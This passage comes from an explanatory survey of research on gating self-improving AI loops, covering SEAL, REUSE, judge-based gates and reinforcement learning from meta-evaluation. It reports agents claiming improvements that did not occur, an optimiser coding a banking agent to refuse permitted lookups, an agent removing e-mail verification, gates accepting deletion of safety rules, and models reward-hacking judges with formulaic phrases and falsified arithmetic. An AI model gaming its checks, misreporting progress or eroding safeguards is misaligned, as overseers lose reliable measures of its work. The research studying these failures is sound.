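Guo and colleagues compared SEAL with five other conditions on Breakout, using six models. Two of these only restrict the agent's tests. In one, the agent may change its tests only by making them stricter, and in the other, the candidate must beat a trivial baseline. In the "own-test gate" condition, the agent's tests decide whether a candidate replaces the incumbent, and a rejected candidate is discarded, as in SEAL. The last column is SEAL with the only change being that the agent also sees the gate scores. The figures are real scores averaged over three runs.

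| Model | No gate | Stricter tests only | Beat a trivial baseline | Own-test gate | SEAL | SEAL, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
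| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

The two restrictions on the agent's tests did little good. Under each, four of the six models did worse than with no gate. An agent can make its tests stricter about situations that seldom come up in real play, and a program can beat a trivial baseline while being much worse than its predecessor. Neither restriction compares the new program with its predecessor, which is the comparison needed to keep a good strategy.

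SEAL has the highest average in every row, with one tie, but the averages are rough because each comes from only three runs. Doubao scores 35.1 ± 26.0 with SEAL and 19.1 ± 17.9 without a gate, where the second figure is half the distance between the best and worst runs. Gemini and Kimi are the only models whose reported spreads with SEAL and without a gate don't overlap.

Revealing the gate scores lowered the average for five models and made no difference for DeepSeek. Guo and colleagues conclude that secrecy is an important part of the method. The direction of the results supports this, but the size of the effect depends heavily on Doubao, which fell from 35.1 to 12.7. The average drop is about 6 points across all six models and about 3 points without Doubao.

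### How much comes from keeping the incumbent

This comparison did not control how many candidates the agent could try under each condition, so SEAL might have gained from extra attempts. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller pilot that used four models and allowed the same number of proposals under each condition.

| Average over four models | No gate | Own-test gate | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
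| Final real score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Points lost between the best version and the final one | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Candidates rejected | 0 | 4 | 6.8 |

SEAL scored 7.7 points higher than having no gate, and a gate using the agent's own tests achieved 6.2 points of that gain, or about 80%. All three conditions found programs of similar quality along the way, but without a gate the agent then overwrote them. For DeepSeek, the own-test gate finished slightly ahead of SEAL, by 16.4 to 16.2.

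This is evidence against the view that an agent's own tests are worthless for deciding what to keep. The tests may still have contributed nothing, since any gate that sometimes rejects a change might help a good version survive longer. A gate that rejected candidates at random, at the same rate, would settle the matter, but none of the six conditions used one. Random rejection seems an unlikely explanation, though, because it would let many bad candidates through, and the average loss from the best version to the final one was only half a point.

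The pilot and the main comparison also gave different results. With the own-test gate, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.2 points in the main comparison and 19.9 in the pilot. SEAL beat that gate by 1.5 points in the pilot, so a few more runs could change the order.

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) treats keeping the old version and having a good test as separate requirements. It argues that a loop should run without a person only if it keeps the old version and someone has measured how reliable its test is. In the Breakout pilot, a gate with rollback brought most of the benefit, even though the gate used the agent's own tests.

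Results in three other games were broadly similar. SEAL did better than no gate in nine of 12 comparisons, tied in two and did worse in one. GPT-5.5's score on Space Invaders rose from 272 to 640. Both ties were in Pong, where the programs lost every point with or without SEAL, so the gate had no good strategy to preserve.

### The information limit

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a gate based on the agent's own evidence can fail. Take any gate that relies only on what the agent can see, such as its code, its tests and their results. Let α be the probability that the gate rejects a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent, and β the probability that it accepts one that is worse. Then

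α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

P₊ is the probability distribution of the visible evidence when the candidate is no worse, and P₋ is the distribution when it is worse. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P₊ and P₋ assign to any single event, such as "all tests pass". It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if the evidence always shows whether the candidate is worse.

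To prove this, let R be the set of evidence that leads the gate to reject. Then α = P₊(R) and β = 1 − P₋(R), so α + β = 1 − (P₋(R) − P₊(R)). The difference in brackets can't be larger than the total variation distance between P₊ and P₋.

Suppose all tests pass for 95% of harmless candidates and 75% of harmful ones, and the gate has no other evidence. The distance is then 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.2. A gate that accepts whenever all tests pass will wrongly reject 5% of harmless candidates and wrongly accept 75% of harmful ones. These error rates add up to 0.8. Another rule could lower one rate by raising the other, but no rule can bring the sum below 0.8, so at least one rate must be 0.4 or higher.

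Guo and colleagues point out that self-written tests can still be good evidence under this bound. If good and bad candidates produce very different test results, the distance is large and the bound allows an accurate gate. The same arithmetic applies to a hidden test, so SEAL helps only to the extent that its gate scores separate good candidates from bad ones better than the agent's own evidence does.

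*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a different limit that does not depend on noisy evidence. If a proposed update can be any program, including one that refers to itself, no gate that always reaches a decision can guarantee that it accepts every real improvement and nothing else. This holds even when the proposer cannot see the gate. Limiting the evaluation and the number of candidates removes the problem, but the guarantee then covers only the score that the gate measures.

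### When the gate test is wrong

The gate score can rise while real performance falls. In a longer SEAL run on Breakout with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gate accepted two early versions. The second raised the gate score from 12.7 to 14.2, but real performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates, which had gate scores between 5.7 and 8.0.

Those rejections prevented further large losses, but they kept the worse of the two accepted versions in place. SEAL compares each candidate only with the incumbent, so it did not go back to the earlier program. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's would have kept that program available, but the system would still have needed a more accurate score to identify it as the better one.

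Guo and colleagues describe the gate test as a finite sample and claim only that SEAL reduces large regressions. A larger sample of games would reduce errors due to chance, but it would not correct a lasting difference between test conditions and real use.

### Self-written tests in business software

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) examines self-written tests in work closer to commercial software. An AI builder interviews a simulated business user, explores the company's data and tools, and builds an agent for a task such as checking invoices or changing airline bookings. The builder also writes its own benchmark and tries to improve the agent, keeping a new version only if it scores higher on that benchmark. The researchers then score the agent on cases that were unavailable during the build. Unlike SEAL's gate test, these held-out cases are not used to decide which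 versions to keep.

Srivastava and colleagues tracked the builder's own grade and the held-out score through 24 improvement steps in 13 agents built by Claude Opus 4.8. The builder's grade rose by an average of 16.9 points per agent, and the held-out score rose by 3.2. The two moved in the same direction in 10 of the 11 steps where both changed. In six other steps, the builder's grade rose while the held-out score stayed the same.

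The two gains come from different cases and different scoring rules, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of inflation. The comparison also leaves out eight of the model's 21 builds, because their self-grades reached the maximum at the first step and could not rise further. Across all seven models in the study, 86 of 132 builds reached at least 99% on their own benchmarks, which had a median of only 7.5 cases.

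A wrong assumption got into both the tests and the code of one banking agent. GPT-5.5, the builder, treated the agent as unable to look up customers by name or e-mail address, although tools for both existed. One of the builder's five test cases rewarded the agent for asking for a customer ID instead, and the optimiser then changed the agent's code so that it refused to look people up any other way. The internal score rose from 0.785 to 1.0, but the agent succeeded in 5 of 97 cases in the held-out trial that the researchers reviewed.

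Srivastava and colleagues tested whether the improvement stage helped by comparing 252 builds, some with it and some without, across three models. They found no detectable effect, but with only three builds for each combination of model, task and setting, they could have missed a real change of several points in either direction.

Missing information probably explains some of the shortfall. The simulated user reveals many requirements only when the builder asks, and the best model obtained 65% of them. When the researchers supplied the full specification instead, scores rose in all four comparisons, by 6.8 to 19.8 points. The researchers did not test whether those gains exceeded the normal variation between builds. The builder was in a similar position to the Atari agent with altered controls, but it could have asked for the missing requirements.

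Machine-written tests can also be too strict. *Veritas* reports that generated tests for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, mostly err by rejecting correct solutions, while the official tests more often accept wrong ones. Veritas generates tests for a given task without revising the solution alongside them, which may be why its tests tend to be too strict rather than too lenient.

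### A judge that can read everything except the result

A developer without a hidden test might ask a stronger model to review each change. Park and Choi (2026) tried this in a pilot study, reported in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* Their agent edits a website's signup pages to increase signups from simulated visitors. The number of signups depends on four features: a clear prompt to sign up, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The simulator runs on a separate network that the agent cannot reach.

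The researchers compared three ways to decide which changes to keep. The first relied on the agent's own report. The second used a stronger model as a judge, which had access to the full files, the latest change and its own past verdicts, and was told to reject a change unless the evidence supported it. The third used the simulator's signup count. The researchers ran each method three times, with six rounds per run, for a total of 54 rounds. The agent claimed an improvement in every round, but signups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

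| What decides | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes rejected | Peak signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 100% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger judge | 40% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

All three arrangements averaged 33.3 signups at the start and made large gains in the first round. The agent's later edits were plausible but often harmful. In one case the judge approved a short piece of social proof (evidence that other people use the service) above the signup button, and signups fell by 10.

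The simulator's perfect record follows from its design. The same simulator selects which changes to keep and computes the final score, so it cannot accept a change that lowers that score. SEAL's final evaluation was separate from its gate test, which let Guo and colleagues find that the two disagreed.

Park and Choi then gave the judge a task whose success was visible in the page itself, with requirements such as an e-mail field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. This time the judge accepted no unhelpful changes. They conclude that the problem on the original task was the judge's lack of access to the outcome, which a better judge would not have solved.

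The control task supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second. On the signup task, the judge's two error rates add up to 0.775. By the information limit, the total variation distance of the evidence it read must have been at least 0.225, so the text did contain some useful information, and a better judge might have extracted more. The sample is also small, with only 18 rounds, and the rates work out to 4 of 10 unhelpful changes accepted and 3 of 8 helpful ones rejected. The size of the gap also depends partly on how strongly Park and Choi chose to make each page feature affect signups.

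In their study, the final average was 110.0 signups when the simulator returned only its verdict and 113.0 when it also returned the numbers. Revealing the scores did no visible harm, whereas most models in the Breakout experiment did worse with the scores revealed. This may be because the experiment measured signups, so an agent that adapted to the signup count was still working toward the intended outcome.

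However, a signup count is a narrow measure of a website's quality. In one round the agent removed the step that verified a new user's e-mail address, and the simulator scored the change as an improvement. The judge had rejected the change because it would inflate the count with unverified accounts.

Gates that compare a candidate with the incumbent can also miss the loss of a backup safeguard. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) studied agents with several overlapping rules against using another person's login details. Deleting one rule changed almost nothing a gate could measure, because the remaining rules still prevented the harm. In one run, a gate that checked for harm accepted three deletions in a row. The final agent misused login details in 2.5% of runs with its original model, and in 57.5% when the researchers switched it to a weaker one.

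## How many times one test set can be used: REUSE

In SEAL's main experiments, an agent got at most ten yes-or-no answers from the hidden test. A loop that runs for hundreds of rounds needs many more. Few developers can realistically write a new test for each round, so they have to reuse the same questions, which makes the results less and less trustworthy. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution), a gate that accounts for this by requiring stronger evidence as the run goes on.

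### A loop that gains five points from nothing

Chen and colleagues give the example of a loop with 99 useless proposals. Luck alone leads to about 4.2 promotions and a final score 2.51 standard errors too high. On a test of 400 pass/fail questions, the standard error for a system with a true accuracy of 80% is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The loop will therefore show a gain of about 5 points even though the system has not improved.

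The size of this false gain depends on how many candidates the loop scores, not on how many rounds it runs. The loop accepts an average of 2.9 candidates out of 25, and 6.5 out of 1,000.

Real candidates answer the same questions, so their errors overlap and the false gain is smaller. If any two versions get different results on 10% of the questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(0.1 / 400), or about 1.6 points. The false gain is then 2.51 × 1.6 / √2, or about 2.8 points. A developer can measure the effect directly by running the loop with shuffled feedback, or with proposals that cannot help, and seeing how much the score rises.

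### Three sources of false promotions

A promotion is false when the new version is no better than the old one on the tasks the test is supposed to represent. Sun and colleagues trace false promotions to three causes.

Picking the best of several candidates by their test scores makes the winner look better than it is. Among eight equally good candidates with independent errors, the highest score is on average 1.4 standard errors above the true value.

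Repeated testing is another problem. A significance test that wrongly passes 5% of useless changes will pass about ten over 200 rounds, even with only one candidate per round. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With eight candidates in each of 200 rounds, the permitted error rate for each comparison is 0.05 / 1,600, or about 0.00003.

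Both problems would exist even with fresh questions every round. The remaining cause, adaptation to earlier results, comes from reusing questions. Suppose an agent tries small changes to the wording of its prompt that make no difference on average. On any one test, some will come out slightly ahead by luck. If the agent combines 25 changes that are each one standard error ahead, their advantages add up to 25 times that of a single change, while the noise grows only √25 = 5 times. The combination is five standard errors ahead, enough to pass almost any ordinary significance test, but it will do no better on new questions.

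The Bonferroni correction does not cover this case because it assumes that nobody used the test results to design the candidates. Hiding the scores is not enough either. Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that sees only which candidates the gate promotes. It attaches each neutral change to a small real improvement, so that a promotion also reveals that the neutral change was lucky. After enough promotions, it submits all the lucky changes together as one worthless candidate, which the gate will accept if its standard rises too slowly.

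### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Two methods from 2015 address the reuse of test data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed the reusable holdout, which draws on differential privacy, a way of adding random noise to answers so that no single item in the data affects them much. The noise hides the test set's peculiarities, so researchers can base new questions on earlier answers without overfitting badly. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, where people submit many slightly different entries. It releases a new score only when an entry is a significant improvement, so competitors learn little from small random gains.

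In practice, reusing a test set has often caused less overfitting than the theoretical worst case. Chen and colleagues cite studies that found this for ImageNet, a widely used image-recognition benchmark, and Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. A likely reason is that the worst case requires someone to hunt for lucky changes and combine them, while most competitors are trying to solve the task. A self-improvement loop falls somewhere in between, because nobody tells it to exploit the test but it automatically keeps whatever raises the score.

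### How REUSE decides

Before the run starts, the developer draws n test items at random from the kind of tasks the system should handle. The proposer never has access to these items but can use any other data. In each round, it submits up to K candidates.

REUSE compares each candidate with the incumbent on the same items. On a pass/fail test, items that both versions pass or both fail say nothing about which is better, so only the disagreements count. Let n₊ be the number of items that the candidate passes and the incumbent fails, n₋ the number for which the reverse is true, and M = n₊ + n₋. If the candidate were no better, each disagreement would favour it with a probability of at most one half, like a coin toss. The p-value is therefore at most the chance of getting n₊ or more heads in M tosses of a fair coin:

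p-value = P(Bin(M, 1/2) ≥ n₊).

Suppose the versions disagree on 200 of 2,000 items, and the candidate wins 115 to 85. Its score is 1.5 points higher. The p-value is about 0.02, which passes a conventional test at the 5% level, but REUSE would reject the candidate even in the first round.

The proposer learns only whether REUSE promoted a candidate and, if so, which one. With eight candidates, there are nine possible answers per round. If the proposer saw the candidates' scores on 2,000 items, each score could take 2,001 values, giving it far more to adapt to.

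Because there are so few possible answers, Sun and colleagues can count every path the run might take. Before anyone looks at the test, one could write down what the proposer would submit after every possible sequence of decisions. This gives a huge tree, but the test items don't influence the candidates along any given branch, so an ordinary significance test is valid for each candidate. If the total probability of error across the whole tree stays below α, so does the probability of error on the branch the run follows.

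There are (t−1 choose p) × K^p possible histories with p promotions before round t. The first factor counts the rounds in which the promotions could have occurred, and K^p counts the candidates that could have won. Each comparison then gets an error budget of

δ = α × w × v / [(t−1 choose p) × K^(p+1)],

where w = 1/[t(t+1)] and v = 1/[(p+1)(p+2)]. The extra K in the denominator covers the K candidates in the current round. After adding up all the histories and candidates for a given t and p, only α × w × v is left. The values of w add up to 1 over all rounds, and so do the values of v over all promotion counts, so the total error cannot exceed α.

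With α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a genuine improvement. SEAL's gate tolerates small losses, which can add up over many promotions. REUSE guards against this kind of drift by keeping the incumbent unless there is strong evidence that the candidate is better.

### The price of each promotion

A stricter test misses more small improvements. The smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is roughly

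√(2dL/n), where L = ln(2/δ)

and d is the share of items on which the two versions disagree. The following table works this out for α = 0.05, eight candidates per round and 10% disagreement.

| Quantity | Round 1, no earlier promotions | Round 50, after five promotions |
|---|---|---|
| w | 1/(1 × 2) = 1/2 | 1/(50 × 51) = 1/2,550 |
| v | 1/(1 × 2) = 1/2 | 1/(6 × 7) = 1/42 |
| Possible histories | 1 | 1,906,884 × 8⁵ ≈ 62 billion |
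| δ, after dividing by the 8 current candidates | 0.0016 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| L = ln(2/δ) | 7.15 | 42.2 |
| Threshold with 2,000 items | √(0.2 × 7.15 / 2,000) = 2.7 points | √(0.2 × 42.2 / 2,000) = 6.5 points |
| Threshold with 10,000 items | √(0.2 × 7.15 / 10,000) = 1.2 points | √(0.2 × 42.2 / 10,000) = 2.9 points |

The formula is an approximation for large tests. With 200 disagreements in round 1, the exact test requires 123 wins and 77 losses, a lead of 2.3 points instead of 2.7.

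Between the two columns, the error budget shrinks by a factor of more than a thousand trillion, but the threshold rises by a factor of only 2.4 because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. Keeping the threshold at 2.7 points in round 50 would take about 11,800 items, nearly six times as many.

Promotions use up the test set much faster than rejections do. If REUSE had rejected everything in the first 49 rounds, the threshold on 2,000 items would be 3.8 points in round 50. The five promotions raise it to 6.5 points. The number of times a developer can use a test set therefore depends mostly on how many changes the loop accepts and how large their benefits are.

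Sun and colleagues also prove that much of the rise in REUSE's threshold is unavoidable for a broad class of gates that compare a standardised gain with a threshold. If the threshold rises much more slowly with the number of promotions, an adaptive proposer can almost certainly force a false promotion. Their proof uses graded scores, so it does not rule out a less demanding method for pass/fail tests.

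### The Covertype experiment

The researchers tried REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset that describes patches of forest. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, repeatedly adjusted a conventional machine-learning program that predicts whether a patch has a particular type of tree cover. The model could change the program's kind of classifier, input features and settings. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. They ran every method 30 times with a test set of 2,000 items and 30 times with one of 10,000.

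Sun and colleagues audited promotions on a separate set of 50,000 examples that no method could use. They called a promotion false if the new version did no better than its predecessor on this set. The audit also has some sampling error, so it may misclassify a few very small changes.

| How the method promotes a candidate | False promotions, 2,000 items | Final gain, 2,000 items | False promotions, 10,000 items | Final gain, 10,000 items |
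|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score wins | 75 of 390 | 7.04 points | 71 | 7.19 points |
| Best score wins, parents from the top four | 89 of 429 | 6.72 points | 59 | 6.85 points |
| Best score wins, parents chosen as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 34 of 193 | 3.89 points | 18 | 4.03 points |
| 5% significance test, no correction | 4 of 193 | 6.45 points | 3 | 7.23 points |
| Significance test with Bonferroni correction | 0 of 38 | 2.35 points | 0 | 6.90 points |
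| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 points | 0 | 7.19 points |

REUSE had no false promotions, while the worst rate among the methods was 89 in 429 (20.7%). REUSE's final performance was within 0.04 points of the best method's at both test sizes.

REUSE did not, however, produce a better final system than the simple rule of promoting the highest score. False promotions mostly did little harm in this experiment. The worst one under the simple rule lost 0.89 points, and later gains made up for such losses. The 2,000-item test overstated the simple rule's final gain by only 0.43 points out of about 7, which fits the mild overfitting on ImageNet and Kaggle. REUSE's benefit here is a record in which each accepted change very probably helped. Such a record matters more when changes are hard to undo or later work builds on them.

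The experiment also provides little evidence that correcting for adaptation was necessary. Bonferroni does not correct for it, and its proposer saw the test scores, yet it had no false promotions either. Even an uncorrected 5% test reduced the false promotions to a few. A small model adjusting a few settings may be bad at exploiting a test.

Bonferroni's much lower gain on 2,000 items can't be attributed to statistics alone, because the two methods differed in other ways too. REUSE's proposer first worked on a draft using 20,000 separate development examples, and submitted it to the hidden test only when it already looked clearly better. A later check with ten new runs used the hidden test only 4.3 times per run on average. With one candidate at a time, the fourth test after three promotions has a threshold of about 3.1 points at 10% disagreement, compared with 6.5 points in the example above.

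Drafting probably explains much of REUSE's advantage. When the researchers dropped the draft and sent one candidate to the hidden test in every round, REUSE made 1.0 promotion per run on 2,000 items and 3.3 on 10,000, compared with 1.3 and 6.5 for Bonferroni. Developers using REUSE therefore also need a good development set to combine small improvements before using up part of the hidden test on them. A combined change can still contain a harmful part if the rest outweighs it.

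To check that the hidden test itself helped screen candidates, the researchers cut the development set to 500 examples and lowered the threshold for submission. Over ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that were no better than the incumbent, and all 47 of its promotions were real improvements. A version that promoted every submission made six false promotions, one of which lost 0.56 points.

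Thirty runs without a false promotion are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% per run, so confidence in the 5% limit comes mainly from the proof. REUSE also calculates a guaranteed minimum for the total improvement, but in the ten-run check this minimum averaged only 0.74 points, while the measured gain was 6.38.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee fails if information about the test reaches the proposer by any other route. An agent might find the scores in a log file, or a developer might look at them and adjust the proposer's instructions. The model may also have seen the questions during training. Restarting the loop with the same test does not restore the error budget, because the developer has learned something from the first run.

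REUSE also certifies only the score it measures. If the website agent from the signup experiment had used it, REUSE could have certified the removal of e-mail verification as a genuine improvement, because signups went up. Sun and colleagues leave controlling additional measures, such as safety and cost, to future work.

An average can rise even as a system loses abilities it used to have. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tracked which mathematics problems a model gained and lost during self-training, and ran an untrained copy through the same tests to measure false alarms. One common measure counts a problem as a new ability if the model failed it in every earlier attempt and later solved it at least once. On this measure the untrained copy, with 128 attempts per problem in each test, appeared to gain 7 of the 25 problems it had not solved before. Requiring two correct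 answers removed the false alarms in that comparison, but over 110 comparisons they still averaged 5.8%. Xu and colleagues therefore pooled 11 tests of the untrained model and compared each problem with that baseline, which removed the false alarms. On a set of 1,163 problems, one self-training method raised average accuracy by 5.6 points while the model lost 106 problems it had previously solved, compared with about 8 from noise alone. A gate based on the average could approve such a change. The study covers only three rounds of training and one family of models, and Xu and colleagues chose the 1,163 problems to make losses easy to see, so the rate of loss may be lower elsewhere.

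A guarantee about one set of tasks may also stop holding when the tasks change, and a self-modifying agent can cause that change itself. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes a gate that tries to allow for this. In each round it runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same batch of tasks and calculates a lower limit for the gain. This limit is "anytime-valid", which means its error rate holds however often the agent looks at the results and whenever it stops. The gate then subtracts an allowance for the shift that the edit may cause, and accepts the candidate if the result is no worse than a small permitted loss. Each decision leaves a certificate that people can inspect later. Sengupta acknowledges that, unlike Sun and colleagues, he does not prove that the combined method is safe when the agent adapts its proposals to earlier decisions.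 He also left the gate out of his live coding experiments because it took too long to run, so the gains he reports there, such as 34 solved tasks out of 52 instead of 29, don't show whether the gate works.

The new version can even change the environment so much that the best candidate on the test is a poor choice in use. When a self-driving car changes lanes, for example, other drivers react. In *When Better Gets Worse*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "improvement fidelity" to mean how well gains on a proxy test, which takes few resources, match gains after deployment. In 51 of 90 decisions from two poker games and a set of multi-agent simulations, none of the candidates that scored best on the proxy test was also best once the environment had responded. In one of the poker games, the share of apparent improvements that turned into losses rose from 2.5% to 51.7% when opponents had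 eight steps to adapt instead of one. Adding questions to the proxy test would not fix this. Wang and colleagues instead run a few realistic tests, which take more resources, and choose the candidates for them by how much each result is likely to improve the final choice for the resources it uses. In a driving simulation with eight candidates, their final choice fell short of the best available one by 0.0055 on average, compared with 0.0435 when the tests were spread evenly. The benefit was small in one poker game and unclear in the multi-agent simulations, and all the deployments were simulated.

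## A small share of known answers in training: reinforcement learning from meta-evaluation

REUSE decides whether to promote a finished candidate. A check at that stage may come too late for a system that trains its own weights, because the score influences each of the many small updates made along the way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on its own judgements until its accuracy collapsed. Showing the judge the correct answer to one problem in a hundred prevented most of the damage.

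In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, each answer is scored, and training adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. The scores usually come from human preferences or from a check against known answers, but a language model can also supply them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had one model write several answers to each instruction and grade them itself. They then trained it to prefer the answers with higher grades and repeated the cycle with the updated model. This saves a great deal of human labour, but training can reinforce any bias in the model's grading.

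### How a judgement becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from meta-evaluation (RLME) uses a generator, which solves problems, and one or more evaluators, which answer questions about the solutions. Rentschler and Roberts call these "meta-questions" because the same wording works for every problem in a dataset, as "Is the answer correct?" does and "Is the answer 5?" does not.

The evaluator doesn't write a review. The training program reads off the probability that the evaluator would reply "yes" and calculates the reward as

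r = Σⱼ vⱼ Σₖ wₖ ln pⱼₖ,

where pⱼₖ is the probability that evaluator j gives the desired reply to question k. The developers choose the weights vⱼ and wₖ in advance, according to how much each evaluator and each question should count. With one evaluator, one question and weights of 1, the reward is just ln p.

The generator writes six solutions to each problem, and the program compares each solution's reward with the average of the six. Suppose the evaluator gives three solutions a probability of 0.9 and the other three 0.3. Their rewards are −0.11 and −1.20, and the average is −0.65. Training then makes the first three more likely and the other three less likely. This calculation doesn't use the true answer, so if the evaluator rates incorrect solutions above correct ones, training reinforces the mistakes.

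### The early gains

In the main experiment, Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The same model was both generator and evaluator, so every update also changed the evaluator. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% in six runs. A second version, rewarded for matching the correct answers, improved at almost the same rate.

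Some of this gain probably came from learning the answer format. An answer counted only if the model put a whole number in a prescribed box, and the evaluator had instructions to treat an answer it could not find as wrong. A model that could already do the maths would therefore gain many points just by following the format.

Freezing the evaluator at its starting weights made little difference, so changes in the evaluator were not the main problem at this stage. With two other frozen evaluators, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, accuracy peaked and then began to fall.

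### The late collapse

Rentschler and Roberts then repeated the self-evaluation experiment and kept training long after accuracy levelled off. Eventually accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought the model was still improving.

The solutions had become formulaic. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others included phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one problem, a customer has ordered $15 of food and needs to reach $18 for free delivery. The model gave the answer as 12 before doing any arithmetic, wrongly put the order total at $18, and finished with 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. Rentschler and Roberts think the generator was exploiting acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question.

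The researchers also tried using several judges, averaging the rewards from the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the generator found wording that most of the judges accepted.

Something similar can happen when a loop edits prompts instead of weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that opened every explanation with a rigid preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The scores rose even though the preamble added no meaning.

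### Known answers at 10% and 1%

To stop the collapse, Rentschler and Roberts took a small share of the training problems and put the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt, just before the question "Is the answer correct?" They did not give it to the generator, and they left the other problems unchanged. The reward was still the logarithm of the probability of "yes", so it depended on the evaluator's judgement rather than on a direct check against the known answer.

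With known answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training. With 1%, it declined only slightly. Each update used 96 problems, so at 1% the evaluator received about one correct answer per update.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these answers anchor what the evaluator counts as correct. However, the updates train the model only on its solutions, not on its "yes" or "no" replies, so any such effect must be indirect. The logarithm in the reward offers another possible explanation. Once the generator has learned to produce solutions the evaluator accepts, all its solutions to an ordinary problem may get probabilities of 0.98 or 0.99. Their rewards then differ by only 0.01, and the problem has little influence on training. On a problem with a known answer, a correct solution might get 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01, a difference in reward of 4.6, so one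 such problem could outweigh 99 ordinary ones.

If this explanation is right, known answers would be better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one. Training can reinforce a correct solution only if the generator produces at least one among the six, and after a full collapse the generator may no longer do so. The experiment did not test this.

It also does not show how long the protection lasts. Rentschler and Roberts give the length of the extended runs only relative to the point where accuracy levelled off. The known answers prevented the collapse during those runs, but the slight decline at 1% might continue in a longer one. The result also comes from one small model on easy maths problems, so it does not establish that 1% would be enough for other systems.

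A known answer helps only if the evaluator uses it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes another experiment on GSM8K, in which a smaller judge saw the correct answer to every problem and scored each solution from 1 to 5. The judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy peaked early because the model had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Penalties that restrained training prevented the worst of this. There is little reason to use a model to check answers when a program can compare the two numbers directly.

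### Tasks without checkable answers

The method would be most valuable if a few known answers could also keep training reliable on tasks without them. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

Rentschler and Roberts did not test this directly. In the closest experiment, they trained a model on 1,600 reading-comprehension questions from eight datasets. The reward combined an exact match to the correct answer with meta-questions about whether the model had relied only on the supplied text. On FaithEval, a benchmark whose texts contradict common knowledge, the model scored 70.4%, compared with 61.8% when trained on exact matching alone and 28.2% before training. But every training question had a known answer, so the experiment provides little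 evidence about whether a few would be enough. The combined reward also reduced average accuracy on the eight datasets from 62.1% to 57.0%. On DROP, which requires reasoning with numbers, accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%.

Showing the generator known answers can do harm. In another experiment, the researchers gave the generator the correct answer during training and a random one at test time. Models trained for correctness, by exact matching or by the usual meta-question, learned to justify whatever number they were given. One correctly calculated that a program had 366 downloads, then changed a monthly figure from 126 to 300 to reach the 540 in its prompt. When the researchers instead asked the evaluator whether the reasoning led logically from question to answer, the trained model scored over 80% despite the misleading numbers.

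*Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that models occasionally kept gaming the reward on unlabelled data even when the labelled data gave reasonable signals. One fix was to give no reward for code shorter than four lines, but such fixes sometimes left a model with no reward at all.

For open-ended work, a human rating is the closest thing to a known answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge tuned on 15 code directories matched 80% of the human labels on those directories, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. If the 54 include the original 15, it matched only about 41% on the rest. To make a small labelled share representative, developers should draw it at random from all the tasks, and keep some of the labels aside to test the judge.

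### Collapse with a correct reward

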